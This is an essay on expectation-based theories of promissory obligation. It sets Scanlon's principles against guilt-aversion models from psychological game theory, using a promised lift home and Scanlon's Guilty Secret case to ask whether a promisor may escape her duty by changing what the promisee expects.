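# When a Promise Binds Through Expectations: The Incentive to Change What the Promisee Believes

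## How a promise can bind through expectations

A promise is an undertaking by one person, the promisor, to another, the promisee, to do something or to refrain from doing it. Few people doubt that promises ought to be kept, but unlike the duty not to harm, which is owed to everybody, the duty to keep a promise is owed only to the promisee, and only because the promisor chose to say certain words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) recounts that David Hume compared the idea that words and will alone could create such a duty to transubstantiation. Expectation theories try to explain the duty by the words' effect on the promisee, who comes to believe that the promisor will perform and may plan his day around it. On these theories, the promisor has a duty because she produced that belief, reliance or trust.

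Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, discusses a driver who has led someone to expect a lift home and then finds the trip inconvenient. Suppose she promised at noon to give the lift at six, but by five she would rather not go. If her duty comes from the passenger's belief that she will turn up, it seems she can either drive or make sure that by six the passenger no longer expects a lift. The second option may be much easier. An agent who keeps promises only for the sake of other people's expectations therefore has a motive to change those expectations. Whether a particular expectation theory lets her escape the duty this way depends on which belief the duty is based on and when the promisee must hold it.

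A promisee has assurance when he believes, and wants to believe, that the promisor will perform. He relies on that assurance when he plans or acts on it. The passenger relies on the driver if he turns down another colleague's offer. He can have assurance without relying on it, for instance if he had no other way home to give up. The promisee releases the promisor by consenting to non-performance, which ends the duty.

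### Assurance, reliance and trust

Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, writes that the idea that promises bind through expectations arguably goes back to Jeremy Bentham's "disappointment-prevention principle". Bentham called what people feel when they suddenly lose an enjoyment they had counted on the "pain of disappointment". Henry Sidgwick, another classical utilitarian, held a related view. A utilitarian who judges each act by its consequences gives a past promise no weight of its own and considers the harm that breaking it would do now. The older entry on promises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the promisee's disappointed expectation first among these harms, and adds the damage to people's trust in the promisor and in promises generally.

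Later writers kept the appeal to expectations but mostly dropped the utilitarianism. They disagree about what the promisee must believe or do before the promisor has a duty. T. M. Scanlon thinks the promisee must be assured that the promisor will keep the promise. The passenger wants to know that the lift will come, the driver deliberately gives him grounds to believe it, and he does believe it. The passenger doesn't have to act on this belief for the driver to have a duty, and a driver who stays away wrongs him even if he loses nothing as a result.

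Judith Jarvis Thomson treats a promise as an invitation to rely. On her definition, which Roth (2016) quotes in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*, a speaker gives his word only if he asserts something and thereby invites the hearer to rely on its truth, and only if the hearer accepts the invitation. Philosophers call this acceptance "uptake". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reliance theories require that the promisee actually suffer some loss before there is a wrong, but Thomson's definition does not mention loss.

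Daniel Friedrich and Nicholas Southwood proposed in 2011 that the promisor invites trust. Trust is more than a forecast, because it involves some faith in the promisor's character regarding the promised act. If a passenger expects a lift only because the driver has to pass his house anyway, he isn't trusting her to give it.

Some writers use "expectation theory" more broadly than others. *The value of a promise* (1992), for example, distinguishes it from "reliance theory" and treats Scanlon's account as a development of both. The broad sense, which covers all three accounts, is the useful one here because each makes the duty depend on something in the promisee's mind that the promisor might be able to alter.

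In two rival kinds of theory, the duty has a different source. According to practice theories, such as John Rawls's, promising is a beneficial social institution with rules, and someone who breaks a promise takes unfair advantage of it. According to authority theories, such as Owens's, a promise gives the promisee the right to decide whether the promisor must act.

### Scanlon's four principles

Scanlon set out his theory in the article "Promises and Practices" (1990) and again in chapter 7 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In the book he defends contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it violates principles for conduct that nobody could reasonably reject. He proposes four such principles, M, D, L and F, about the expectations that people create in one another. Only F requires the person who created an expectation to do what the other person expects.

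Principle M, for manipulation, limits how one person may get another to act. Suppose two strangers stand on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's hunting weapon at his feet. One gets the other to throw first by leading him to expect a throw in return, then walks away. He has done wrong, even though the two share no custom of promising. Lee's *Scanlon's Principle M* quotes the principle, which concerns an act X that A wants B to do, and that B is free to refuse and otherwise would refuse. Without "special justification", A may not get B to do X by leading B to expect a return Y that B wants and would not otherwise expect, when A "has no intention of doing Y if B does X" and can foresee that B will suffer significant loss if A does not do Y. Because M depends on A's intention at the time, it does not apply to a driver who honestly meant at noon to drive and changed her mind at five.

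Principle D, for due care, requires people to take care not to give others reasonable but false expectations about what they will do, when they have good reason to think the others would lose significantly by relying on those expectations. It applies even without an exchange or a bad intention. A driver who offers a lift without checking whether she has the car that day violates D if she could see that her passenger stood to lose significantly by relying on the offer. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, reports that Scanlon condemns negligent as well as deliberate misleading because people have strong reason not to want their plans thwarted whenever it suits somebody else.

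M and D apply when the expectation arises. Principle L, for loss prevention, applies afterwards. *Promissory Obligation and Its Structure of Justification* (Zhang 2015) illustrates it with another example of a lift. Someone needs to get to the airport, and a friend tells him, without promising, that she has tomorrow off and should be able to take him. She then learns that she has to work. She does not have to drive him, but she cannot simply let him miss his flight. Under L, a person who has intentionally or negligently led someone to expect an act, and has good reason to think that he will suffer significant loss if she does not do it, "must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss". Zhang points out that timely warning, fair compensation or performance may each be enough, depending on the case.

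Owens derives similar duties from the ethics of prediction. In his example, a woman has hired a coach to an anti-war demonstration. A friend tells her that he has not quite decided but will probably come, and that she can sensibly keep him a seat. He must not say this just to get rid of her, and his prediction must fit what he knows about himself, including any weakness for Saturday-morning amusements. If the morning's newspapers persuade him that the war is justified, he must warn her so that she can fill the seat, but his prediction does not oblige him to march.

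Principle F, for fidelity, goes all the way to the act. It has six conditions, and in the case of the lift they come to this:

1. The driver, voluntarily and on purpose, leads the passenger to expect that she will drive him home unless he agrees to her not doing so.
2. She knows that he wants this assurance.
3. She acts in order to give it to him, and has good reason to believe that she has succeeded.
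4. He knows that she has these beliefs and intentions.
5. She intends him to know this, and knows that he does.
6. He knows that she has this knowledge and this intention.

The last three conditions ensure that neither party has to guess what the other intends. When all six conditions hold, the driver must drive. In the 2001 version, which Thomsen quotes, Scanlon replaced "voluntarily" with a fuller requirement that the promisor act without "objectionable constraint" and either understand her situation or be able to understand it.

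Under F, either special justification or the promisee's consent can release the promisor from the duty. Scanlon's list of special justifications, as Lewinsohn gives it, covers cases of immorality, emergency, threat, paternalism and permission, and Lewinsohn mentions that one might be tempted to add a dramatic and unforeseen change of circumstances, such as a pandemic. None of these applies to a driver who merely finds the trip inconvenient. As for consent, the duty holds "unless B consents to X's not being done". Consent is also part of what the promisee expects under the first condition, so the passenger believes that he will get his lift unless he agrees to go without it.

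### Why F asks for performance

Scanlon argues for F by weighing the value of assurance against the burden on the speaker. Thomsen explains that value with a mother who asks her son to promise to look after his younger brother on a trip abroad. She would like some peace of mind, but she mainly wants somebody to look after the boy. Scanlon also ranks getting the promised act above peace of mind. This ranking matters for an agent tempted to change what the promisee believes, because if peace of mind were the whole value of assurance, a comforting falsehood would provide it just as well.

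The burden is light, because a speaker who does not want to be bound only has to add that she may change her mind. Scanlon's defence of F therefore includes one honest way of managing expectations, which the driver could have used at noon but not at five.

F also applies to assurances that aren't promises. *Contract, from promise to commodity* (Encarnacion 2016) recalls Scanlon's example of a man who swears on his honour as a member of the Sacred Brotherhood of Reindeer. His oath may fully assure the hearer without being a promise. With a promise, the assurance rests on the promisor's seeing that it would be wrong to let the promisee down. *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe* (van Roojen) quotes Scanlon's short version, in which "I promise to be there" has the effect of "I will be there" followed by "Trust me."

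This looks circular. The passenger expects the lift because the driver has a duty to provide it, but under F she has that duty only if he expects the lift. Scanlon answers by appealing to the duties against misleading people, which hold before anyone has promised anything. A driver who takes those duties seriously would try to convince the passenger that she means to drive only if she did mean to. He therefore has reason to believe in her intention, and F can then give her a duty to provide the lift. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace find this inadequate and argue that the social practice of promising supplies the missing reason for belief. Van Roojen replies that F doesn't require the expectation to exist before the duty. He thinks the question is whether a belief can have the right kind of support from a duty it helps to create, and argues that it can. Still, Scanlon's answer seems to establish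 less than F requires. The driver could firmly intend at noon to drive and change her mind at five, and assurance is supposed to give the passenger some protection against that.

Other critics accept that the expectation exists but doubt that it creates a duty to perform. Lewinsohn describes Jacob, a high-school senior whose father is losing sleep over the thought that he might enlist. Jacob sincerely reassures him by listing his reasons against it: the country's conduct in the war, his shin splints, a new girlfriend and their plans for college. Then the romance ends, he hears of boots that will protect his legs, a close friend dies in the fighting, and he prepares to enlist. Jacob seems to have met every condition of F, yet Lewinsohn judges that he does not owe it to his father to stay out, though he would if he had promised. A defender of F might reply that Jacob never led his father to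 expect him to stay out *unless the father consented*. But on the plainest reading, to expect that is only to expect that either Jacob will stay out or his father will consent, and any reason to believe that Jacob will stay out is already a reason to believe that one or the other will happen. Owens makes the related point that a confident prediction can give the hearer as much certainty as a declared intention, yet a predictor never has to make his prediction come true. Scanlon agrees about predictions and holds that a timely warning is enough there, so he has to explain why the same interest in knowing what will happen should demand more of a promisor.

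### What the duty might follow

All six conditions of F describe the situation at noon, and none requires the passenger to still expect the lift at six. Read literally, F therefore does not release a driver who destroys the expectation at five, because she already has the duty and the passenger has not consented. But the argument for F appeals to the value of assurance, and by six the passenger may have no assurance left to protect. An expectation theorist has to decide what the duty depends on, and there are at least four candidates.

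The duty might depend on what the passenger expected when the driver made the promise at noon. Later changes of belief would then make no difference, although a promise that never produced a belief would produce no duty. Or the duty might depend on what the passenger expects at six, when performance is due. In that case, the driver would have all afternoon to change that expectation.

Bentham's remarks suggest that what matters is instead the disappointment the promisee actually feels. A passenger who has forgotten the promise feels none. If a passenger hears at five that the driver is not coming, he is disappointed then, so telling him changes when he feels the disappointment and perhaps lessens it, but does not prevent it.

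Finally, the duty might depend on the loss that comes from reliance, as it does under Principle L. Suppose that at three the passenger turned down the other colleague's offer. If he then forgets the driver's promise, he will not be disappointed in her, but he will still have no way home. A warning can fix this if it reaches him while the colleague is still in the building, but not if it comes at six.

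### Five ways to change the belief

The driver who wants the passenger not to be expecting her at six has these ways of getting there, some of which need very little effort on her part:

- She can warn him. She tells him at five that she is not coming, and he may have time to arrange something else.
- She can obtain his release. She asks him to let her off and he agrees, perhaps gladly, perhaps because she has pressed him or told him a false story.
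- She can benefit from disbelief. She has let him down so often that when she promised at noon he did not believe a word of it.
- She can erase the belief, or let time do it. He expected the lift at noon and has forgotten about it by six, with or without her help.
- She can prevent the belief from forming. She says at noon that she may change her mind, or, less candidly, she keeps the offer so vague that he never counts on it.

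## The promised lift, worked with numbers

Any one of these five routes leaves the driver free to stay at home. Her passenger's expectation might enter her reasons in two ways, and how much the routes tempt her depends on which one applies.

One driver treats her duty to come at six as a constraint that lasts only as long as the passenger expects her. If he stops expecting her, she may stay away, but this gives her no reason to want him to stop. Similarly, a cat-sitter's duty ends when the owner comes home, but she doesn't try to bring the owner home early to end it.

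Another driver tries to minimise the total of her time, her petrol and the passenger's disappointment. Her car is old and may not start, and if it doesn't, a passenger who half expected to walk will be less upset than one who was sure of his lift. So unlike the first driver, she has a reason to lower the passenger's expectations even when she fully intends to drive.

The first driver is the safer one to deal with on evenings when she is glad to drive. Suppose instead that driving costs her $6 in time and petrol, and that an awkward phone call, which would end the passenger's expectation, costs her $1. Her constraint forbids only staying away from a passenger who still expects her, so she can drive for $6, or call for $1 and stay at home. If she simply prefers the cheaper evening, she calls, as she will whenever driving costs more than ending the expectation. If the phone is dead, the constrained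 driver must drive whatever it costs her, while the cost-minimiser stays away if driving would cost her more than the passenger's disappointment does.

### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

Ordinary game theory has trouble representing the cost-minimiser because it gives each player a fixed payoff for each way the game can end. For her, leaving the passenger at the kerb is worse the more confidently he expected a car. In 1989 the economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti proposed psychological game theory, in which payoffs can depend on what the players believe as well as on what they do.

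Their opening example, quoted in full in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020), is about a woman who can send a man flowers or chocolates. He likes both, and she enjoys surprising him. If she thinks he expects flowers, she sends chocolates, and vice versa, so she cannot settle on either gift if he predicts her correctly. In the only equilibrium, she chooses each with probability one half. An ordinary finite game in which only one player moves always has an equilibrium without randomising, so no fixed values for flowers and chocolates could reproduce her problem.

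The 1989 theory let payoffs depend only on the beliefs players hold before the game begins, but a phone call at five changes a belief during the game. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) extended the theory to beliefs that players revise as they play.

The same two economists had already given the cost-minimising driver's motive a formula. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, call it "simple guilt":

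guilt = θ × max(0, E − G)

Here E is what the other person expected to get, G is what he got, and θ is the guilty player's sensitivity to guilt. The "max" means she feels no guilt if he got at least as much as he expected. Strictly, the 2007 definition counts only the part of the shortfall she could have prevented, but in the lift example she could have prevented all of it. She chooses the action that maximizes her material payoff minus her guilt.

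In their survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg illustrate the formula with a traveller tipping a cab driver. Each dollar she withholds from the tip she believes the driver expects saves her a dollar but causes guilt equivalent to losing θ dollars. She therefore tips exactly what she believes the driver expects if θ is above 1, and nothing if it is below 1.

### The choice at five o'clock

Suppose the lift is worth $10 to the passenger and he thinks the driver will come with probability 0.9, so he expects $9 on average. The driver's sensitivity is 1, meaning she minds a dollar of his disappointment as much as losing a dollar of her own. Driving still costs her $6 and the phone call $1.

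The 2007 formula measures E before play starts, but suppose first that the driver's guilt depends on what the passenger expects at six, when the lift is due. If she drives, he gets more than he expected, and her only cost is the $6. If she stays away without calling, he gets nothing when he expected $9, so her guilt is 9. If she calls and he fully believes her, he expects nothing and gets nothing, so she pays $1 for the call and feels no guilt.

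She calls to say she will stay at home. He has good reason to believe her, because once he no longer expects a lift, driving would only leave her worse off, so she will do as she said.

The call saves her $5 compared with driving, but he loses a lift worth $10. His disappointment at five doesn't affect her choice, because her guilt depends only on what he expects at six.

### When the passenger sees it coming

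So far the passenger's 0.9 has come from nowhere. A passenger who understood this driver would not be nearly so confident.

Suppose that at noon neither of them knows what driving will cost her that evening. Any figure from $0 to $10 is equally likely, and she finds out at five. He knows all this and how sensitive she is. A level of trust is self-fulfilling if, when he believes she will come with that probability, she does come with that probability.

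In the first case, there are no telephones. If his trust is *q*, he expects to get 10*q* dollars, and she would feel guilt worth 10*q* dollars if she stayed away. She therefore drives whenever driving costs less than that. The cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10, so she drives with probability *q*, and any level of trust from 0 to 1 is self-fulfilling. If his trust is 0.9, she drives whenever the cost is below $9, which happens on nine evenings in ten. If his trust is 0.2, she drives only when the cost is below $2, which happens on two evenings in ten.

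Charness and Dufwenberg (2004), in *Promises & Partnership*, describe how a promise can feed a self-fulfilling circle of beliefs. The promise makes the promisee more trusting, and the promisor performs because she knows this and would feel guiltier about a breach. The published version, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, has a game in which one player, by performing, gives up $4 to bring the other an average of $10. If her sensitivity to guilt is 1, she performs when she thinks the other player's trust, meaning the chance he gives to her performing, is above 0.4. A promise can therefore lead her to perform by raising her estimate of his trust above that level. The circle can also work in reverse, with low expectations removing the guilt. Charness and Dufwenberg point out that bluffing at poker carries no guilt because nobody at the table expects honest talk.

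Every level of trust holds here only because the sensitivity is set at exactly 1. At 0.8, the driver drives with probability 0.8*q*, which is less than the passenger's trust *q* unless *q* is 0, so only 0 holds. At 1.2, only 0 and 1 hold.

The passenger can also show his trust by what he gives up. In the game in *Dynamic psychological games*, Ann can take a safe payment or trust Bob, who will then either share the proceeds or grab them. If Ann is rational and trusts him, she must think he is at least as likely to share as not. Bob can work this out, and his guilt at disappointing so strong an expectation is enough to make him share. Ann can work that out too, so she becomes certain that he will share. Battigalli and Dufwenberg call this psychological forward induction. Now suppose the passenger's colleague offers him a slower lift at three, worth $6 to him. If he turns it down, he must put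 the chance of the driver's coming at 0.6 or more. A driver who hears about this can rule out any level of trust below 0.6, so she knows that her guilt if she stays away will be at least 6.

If the driver has her telephone back, she can warn the passenger for $1 and avoid both the drive and the guilt, so she will never drive when it costs her more than $1. Driving costs $1 or less on one evening in ten, so any trust above 0.1 is mistaken, and a passenger who understands her won't trust her more than that. In general, the limit on trust is the cost of the warning in dollars divided by 10.

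Trust can reach 0.1 if she calls whenever driving would cost more than $1 and otherwise drives. At noon he puts the chance of a lift at 0.1. If he has heard nothing by six, he can infer that driving would cost her no more than $1, and he expects her with certainty. Her guilt from staying away would then be 10, so she always drives when she hasn't called, and his inference is correct.

Lower levels of trust remain self-fulfilling for a different reason. Suppose that at six, having heard nothing, his trust in her is still only 0.05. Staying away then costs her 50 cents in guilt, which is less than the cost of a call, so she never calls and he learns nothing from her silence. She drives when it costs less than 50 cents, which has a probability of 0.05, the same as his trust. The self-fulfilling levels now run from 0 to 0.1.

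A more sensitive conscience would not raise the ceiling. A driver five times as sensitive would dread a silent breach five times as much, but she would still pay $1 to call. The phone can help a slightly less sensitive driver. At a sensitivity of 0.8, trust fell to zero without the phone, but it can now reach 0.1 because her silence is informative.

For the passenger, a promise that might have been worth up to $10 is now worth $1 at most, and he does better to leave with his colleague at three. Even if he stayed, his sacrifice would not protect him. It would show the driver that a silent breach would cost her at least $6, but she could call to warn him for $1. Anything else he does to make her feel guiltier about a silent breach has the same limitation. Charness and Dufwenberg ask whether people exploit others' aversion to guilt, and wonder whether researchers hint that they expect their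 papers to be accepted so that a wavering referee will be reluctant to let them down. The passenger might similarly ring at four to say how much he is counting on the driver, but a warning would still cost her only $1. He could also overdo it. The formula treats reasonable and unreasonable expectations alike, but Battigalli and Dufwenberg remark that a traveller whose cab driver expected her entire wallet might find him obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing.

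The driver may lose by this too. She might want something in return for the lift, such as having him cover her shift on Friday. He would have agreed to that for a 0.9 chance of getting home, but he probably wouldn't agree for a 0.1 chance. At noon, she would therefore be better off if she could not telephone him at five.

### Guilt that dates from noon

The sums change if the driver's guilt depends instead on the $9 that the passenger expected when she made the promise.

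| What the driver does | Cost if guilt follows his expectation at six | Cost if guilt follows his expectation at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Drives | 6 | 6 |
| Stays away in silence | 9 | 9 |
| Calls, then stays away | 1 | 10 |

She drives. Calling would cost her $1 and would not reduce her obligation. If the passenger foresees this and the cost of driving is again uncertain, she drives whenever it costs less than 10*q*, where *q* is now his trust at noon. Every level of trust from 0 to 1 is then self-fulfilling, as it was without the telephone.

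An unattractive result is that, on an evening when driving would cost her $9.50, she stays away without calling, since a call would only add $1 to guilt she will have anyway. This happens because the passenger in the example can't do anything useful with a warning. Suppose instead that there is a bus at half past five which is worth $7 to him, and that he will miss it if he waits for her. A call would then leave him $2 short of what he expected at noon. It would cost her $1 plus $2 in guilt, which is less than the $6 in guilt from staying away silently, so she calls. The call reduces her guilt because it lets him get home, regardless of what he believes at six.

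The formula in *Guilt in Games* is closer to the noon version, since it compares what a person gets with what he expected "before play started". To apply it to a promise, somebody has to decide when play starts. It must start after the promise, so that the passenger's expectation includes the promise's effect, but before the driver calls with a warning, so that the warning doesn't wipe out the guilt. Economists commonly treat messages as talk that comes before the game, and treating both the promise and the phone call this way would again give the driver a reason to call. The mathematics works with either starting point, so the reason for choosing noon has to be moral.

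Fixing the date at noon doesn't solve the problem of a vague offer. If he puts the chance of a lift at only 0.5 from the start, she loses 5 by staying away, which is less than she loses by driving. Battigalli and Dufwenberg retell an example of this kind in their survey, from a paper by Carsten Nielsen and Alexander Sebald. Ann has an exam on the morning after Bob's birthday party. She could take it a fortnight later, but Bob doesn't know about the second date. He thinks she has a good excuse, so he doesn't expect her to come. She can therefore stay away without guilt, which gives her a motive never to mention the later date.

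### What the driver thinks he expects

The driver has so far known exactly how much the passenger expects, but in reality she has to guess. Charness and Dufwenberg separate three quantities that are easy to confuse: the probability that the promisor will perform, the promisee's estimate of that probability, and the promisor's estimate of the promisee's estimate. The driver's choice depends on the third, which is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about a belief. If the passenger's trust at noon was 0.9 but the driver thinks it was 0.5, she expects to feel guilt of 5 if she stays away. Driving costs $6, which is more than that, so she stays away.

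So she doesn't have to change his mind. If she can come to believe that he never expected much, she is as free as if it were true, and he hears nothing about it until six. Fixing the expectation at noon doesn't prevent this, because she can misjudge what he expected at noon as easily as what he expects now. It may even make self-deception more tempting, because when a $1 call would remove her guilt, she gains by fooling herself only if she can get her estimate of what he expected below 0.1, whereas once the call is useless, any estimate below 0.6 is enough.

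Rimbaud and Soldà (2024), in *Avoiding the cost of your conscience*, distinguish people with "objective" preferences, who care about the other person's actual expectation, from people with "subjective" preferences, who care about their own belief about it. A driver with objective preferences wants to judge the passenger's expectation correctly, because underestimating it would leave the passenger just as disappointed. A driver with subjective preferences can benefit from underestimating it.

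Rimbaud and Soldà ran an online experiment in which one player could take a payment or pass it up and let a second player divide a sum between them. The payment was either high or low. The second player didn't know which, but could infer that someone who had passed up a high payment expected more in return. Before dividing the money, the second players could consult two sources. One could reveal only that the payment was low, and the other only that it was high. Based on how the second players divided the money, Rimbaud and Soldà classed 44 per cent of them as sensitive to the first player's expectations. Of these, about 60 per cent chose their information in a way that let them expect to keep more for themselves.

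That is evidence that people steer what they learn about someone else's expectations, and many of them evidently did care about those expectations in some way. It is weaker evidence about promises, since the players had made none. The interpretation also assumes, as Rimbaud and Soldà acknowledge, that the size of the forgone payment affects the second player only through what the first player expects. But the second player might return more simply to compensate the first for giving up a high payment.

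The driver may not need to choose her information. Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi (2016), in *Public goods games and psychological utility*, describe the false consensus effect, in which people take their own inclinations as evidence of what others think or will do. A man who isn't inclined to tip may suppose that the cab driver isn't expecting a tip, though the two may be unrelated. In the same way, a driver who would rather stay at home could come to think that her passenger was never really counting on her. The effect is also one reason economists disagree about how to interpret laboratory tests of guilt aversion.

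Psychological game theory can describe someone who chooses which facts to look up or remember. Battigalli and Dufwenberg are less sure how well it can describe people who distort evidence without noticing, because the theory takes a player's beliefs as given and derives the rational choice from them.

A driver might also care more about what the passenger thinks of her afterwards than about his loss. *Guilt in Games* models this separately as "guilt from blame", which depends on how far the other person believes she meant to let him down. In one of its examples, Ann and Bob can each steal from Cleo, who has $2 and will see only that her money has gone. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show that, for a certain range of sensitivities, there is an equilibrium in which both abstain if they feel simple guilt. If they mind only being blamed, that equilibrium breaks down, because Cleo couldn't be sure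 which of them had robbed her. Similarly, a driver who minds only being blamed can let the passenger wait and tell him at ten past six that the road was closed, so she doesn't have to lower his expectation beforehand.

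## Can a timely warning end a promise? Scanlon's Guilty Secret

A driver whose guilt depends on what her passenger expects at six can avoid driving by making a $1 phone call. Some philosophers think this would also be morally permissible if she called early enough. *Promises as protected reasons* (Faggion, 2025) lists seven, including Neil MacCormick, Jan Narveson and Elinor Mason, who hold that the only moral duty connected with a promise is to prevent the harm that a promisee may suffer by reasonably relying on it. On their view, the driver could meet this duty either by driving or by warning the passenger before he acts on his expectation. Scanlon disagrees, and his main evidence is a case in which the promisee never acts on the promise.

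### The embarrassing story

In Scanlon's case of the Guilty Secret, an acquaintance of Harold's knows an embarrassing story about him and promises, at his request, not to tell it. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) recounts Scanlon's stipulation that Harold would have done nothing differently without the promise.

Suppose she rings Harold on Tuesday to say that she is going to tell the story at a dinner on Saturday. Principle L requires her to take reasonable steps to prevent any significant loss he would suffer from having expected her silence. He would suffer no such loss, because the story would embarrass him just as much if she had never promised anything. For the same reason, she has nothing to compensate him for under L. Owens and Scanlon agree that someone who has raised a false expectation should put the other person back where he would have been without it, and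 Harold is already there. Her call therefore satisfies L, though she would have satisfied it without calling. Yet if she tells the story, she breaks her promise and wrongs him.

Scanlon concludes that promisees want something besides protection against loss. On his view, as Owens explains it, a person may want a well-grounded assurance that some awful thing won't happen even if he could do very little to prevent it or prepare for it. A principle that protects this interest can't let the promisor choose between performing and warning, because a warning would be no use to Harold. Principle F therefore requires the promisor to keep the secret unless Harold consents or she has some special justification.

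The example works only if the acquaintance would have been free to tell the story had she not promised. Many people would think it unkind to embarrass Harold at a dinner even without a promise, and a reader who condemns her may partly be reacting to that. But the unkindness is the same either way, and the promise gives Harold a further complaint, which L can't explain. A reliance theorist might also look for something that Harold gave up because of the promise. Perhaps he would have pleaded with her for longer, or told a kinder version of the story himself. Scanlon's stipulation excludes this, and although few people with a secret are so helpless, some surely are.

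### A warning at noon and a warning at five

On Scanlon's account, F does not bind a speaker who warns, while creating the expectation, that she may change her mind. He thinks it would be too burdensome if people needed permission to change any plan they had mentioned. Lewinsohn explains the warning's effect by F's first condition. It requires the passenger to expect that the driver will come unless *he* consents to her not coming, but a passenger who has heard the warning expects her to come unless *she* changes her mind.

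At five o'clock it is too late for this, because the passenger already has his assurance. A phone call is neither his consent nor a special justification for breaking the promise. The call may still be worth making, since it could save him a wait in the cold, and he may release her once he hears her reasons. Friedrich and Southwood (2011), in *Promises and Trust*, agree that a late warning may be better than a silent breach, but hold that the promisee is still entitled to insist that the promise be kept.

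A promisor can alter some promises by giving notice. Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, describe Joel, who wants to find his friend Eve in the crowd at a rally. She promises to wear her red jacket but later prefers a yellow coat. If the coat is as conspicuous and no worse for Joel in other ways, and she tells him in good time, she may wear it. On their account, a promisor may substitute another act if the reason behind the promise clearly favours that act at least as much. A driver who rings at five to say that she has paid for a taxi to collect the passenger may be in Eve's position, but one who rings to say that she is staying at home is not. Harold's acquaintance is not in Eve's position either, because nothing she could offer him would replace her silence.

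Owens gives a counterexample to the idea that the early warning works by making the promisee less confident. A man says that he has now decided to join a demonstration, that it is even more sensible than before to plan on his coming, and that he isn't promising. He doesn't mean the last remark to make his listener any less sure of him, yet it leaves him free not to go. Scanlon says such a remark gives the kind of warning that makes F inapplicable. But F is a principle about expectations, so it is unclear why it should stop applying if the listener is as confident as ever.

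Lewinsohn makes the same objection with Jacob, the student who reassures his father that he won't enlist. Jacob could have added that it would demean them both if he owed his father a choice that ought to be his own. His father would have been just as reassured. An assurance theorist could add a condition to F that the speaker has not disclaimed the duty. But then people could change their duties just by declaring the change, and expectation theories were supposed to explain promises without that power. The disclaimer may also be a greater burden than Scanlon allows. Jacob might find it awkward to say this to a worried parent, and Lewinsohn suggests that people could reasonably reject a principle that made them choose between an awkward disclaimer and a duty whenever they sincerely reassured someone.

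### What assurance supports once it has gone

On Monday Harold's acquaintance promises to keep quiet, and he believes her. On Tuesday she tells him that she won't, and he believes that too. By Saturday he has no assurance left for her to disappoint, and keeping quiet at the dinner can't make up for the assurance he lost, because he will already have spent the week dreading the dinner. Under the wording of F, she still has a duty on Saturday, but it is hard to see how the value of assurance could justify any duty after Tuesday.

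Scanlon might reply that Harold, like the mother in Thomsen's example, wants more than peace of mind. He wants nobody to hear the story, and he wants this as much on Saturday as he did on Monday. But this wish survives the warning because it never depended on the promise. He had the same wish on Sunday, before she had promised anything, and it gave him no claim to her silence then.

Scanlon could try to define assurance so that it depends on the outcome. Friedrich and Southwood note that when he discusses Harold, he comes close to saying that a person has assurance only if his belief is true. Her silence on Saturday would then complete the assurance she gave Harold on Monday. But they point out that nobody could break an ordinary promise on this definition, because an ordinary promise gives assurance, and a breach would show that the promisee never had any. They therefore take assurance to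 be a belief that may turn out false. On that view, Harold already had assurance on Monday.

A better answer starts from the fact that contractualism tests general principles rather than individual acts. An alternative to F would require promisors either to perform or to give timely warning. If everyone followed that rule, Harold's acquaintance could assure him on Monday only that she would either keep quiet or warn him beforehand. Harold wants to be sure of her silence, and on Monday he can reasonably be sure of it only if the rule would still require her to keep quiet on Saturday even if she rings on Tuesday to warn him. So the interest in assurance can support the duty on Saturday because of what that duty allows Harold to believe five days earlier. The passenger whose driver could end her guilt by telephone had the same problem at noon.

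The promisor has little reason to complain, because she could have said on Monday that she might change her mind. Faggion quotes Scanlon as saying that the burdens on both parties matter in deciding whether someone must keep a promise, but that promises would be pointless if certain reasons could justify breaking them. A mere change of mind, even with notice, seems to be one of those reasons.

This argument is most convincing for Harold, who can do nothing with a warning. The passenger can make good use of one if his colleague is still in the building, and a rule that the driver must either perform or warn him would then give him most of what he needs. But if a warning ended a promise whenever it left the promisee no worse off, somebody would have to judge whether he was worse off, and at five o'clock that person would be the driver, who would like to stay at home. Faggion reports Joseph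 Raz's view that a promisee can confidently rely on a promise because the promisor is not free to decide that it no longer benefits the promisee. Van Roojen similarly remarks that if an assurer had really taken into account the interests of the person she let down, that person would presumably have been willing to release her.

People who want the weaker rule can also have it without changing the rule for promises. Faggion contrasts promising to meet a friend with merely arranging to meet. Someone who has promised must go, but someone who has only made an arrangement may cancel if she tells her friend promptly and he hasn't yet acted on it. If he has already waited an hour in a restaurant he doesn't like, she owes him an apology and possibly compensation.

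Scanlon therefore has a good answer, although it moves the promisor's reason for performing away from the promisee's state of mind. If Harold's acquaintance cares only about his assurance, she will have no reason to keep quiet on Saturday. She will keep quiet only if she also cares about following principles that he couldn't reasonably reject. A utilitarian who judges each act by its consequences can't use this answer, because telling the story on Saturday can't change what Harold believed on Monday.

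The answer may also support a rule that Scanlon doesn't accept, one requiring people to make their predictions about themselves come true. Such a rule would let listeners be surer of what speakers will do, and anyone who disliked it could avoid it by adding that he might be wrong. Owens asks what entitles Scanlon to treat promises differently.

### Predictions, decisions and a vaccine

Owens calls the wish to know what will happen an information interest. He argues that if promises served only this interest, a promisor who changed her mind would owe only a timely warning, just as a predictor would.

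In Owens's example of the coach, the friend who would probably come to the demonstration was waiting for Saturday's newspapers before deciding. Suppose he hears of a newspaper strike, so he decides on Friday and announces his decision. If he is only reporting his intention, he may still drop out as long as he gives a warning, but if he commits himself, a warning is not enough. Yet the organiser's interest in knowing whether to fill the seat is the same in each case, and the prediction that he would probably come already made it reasonable to keep a seat for him.

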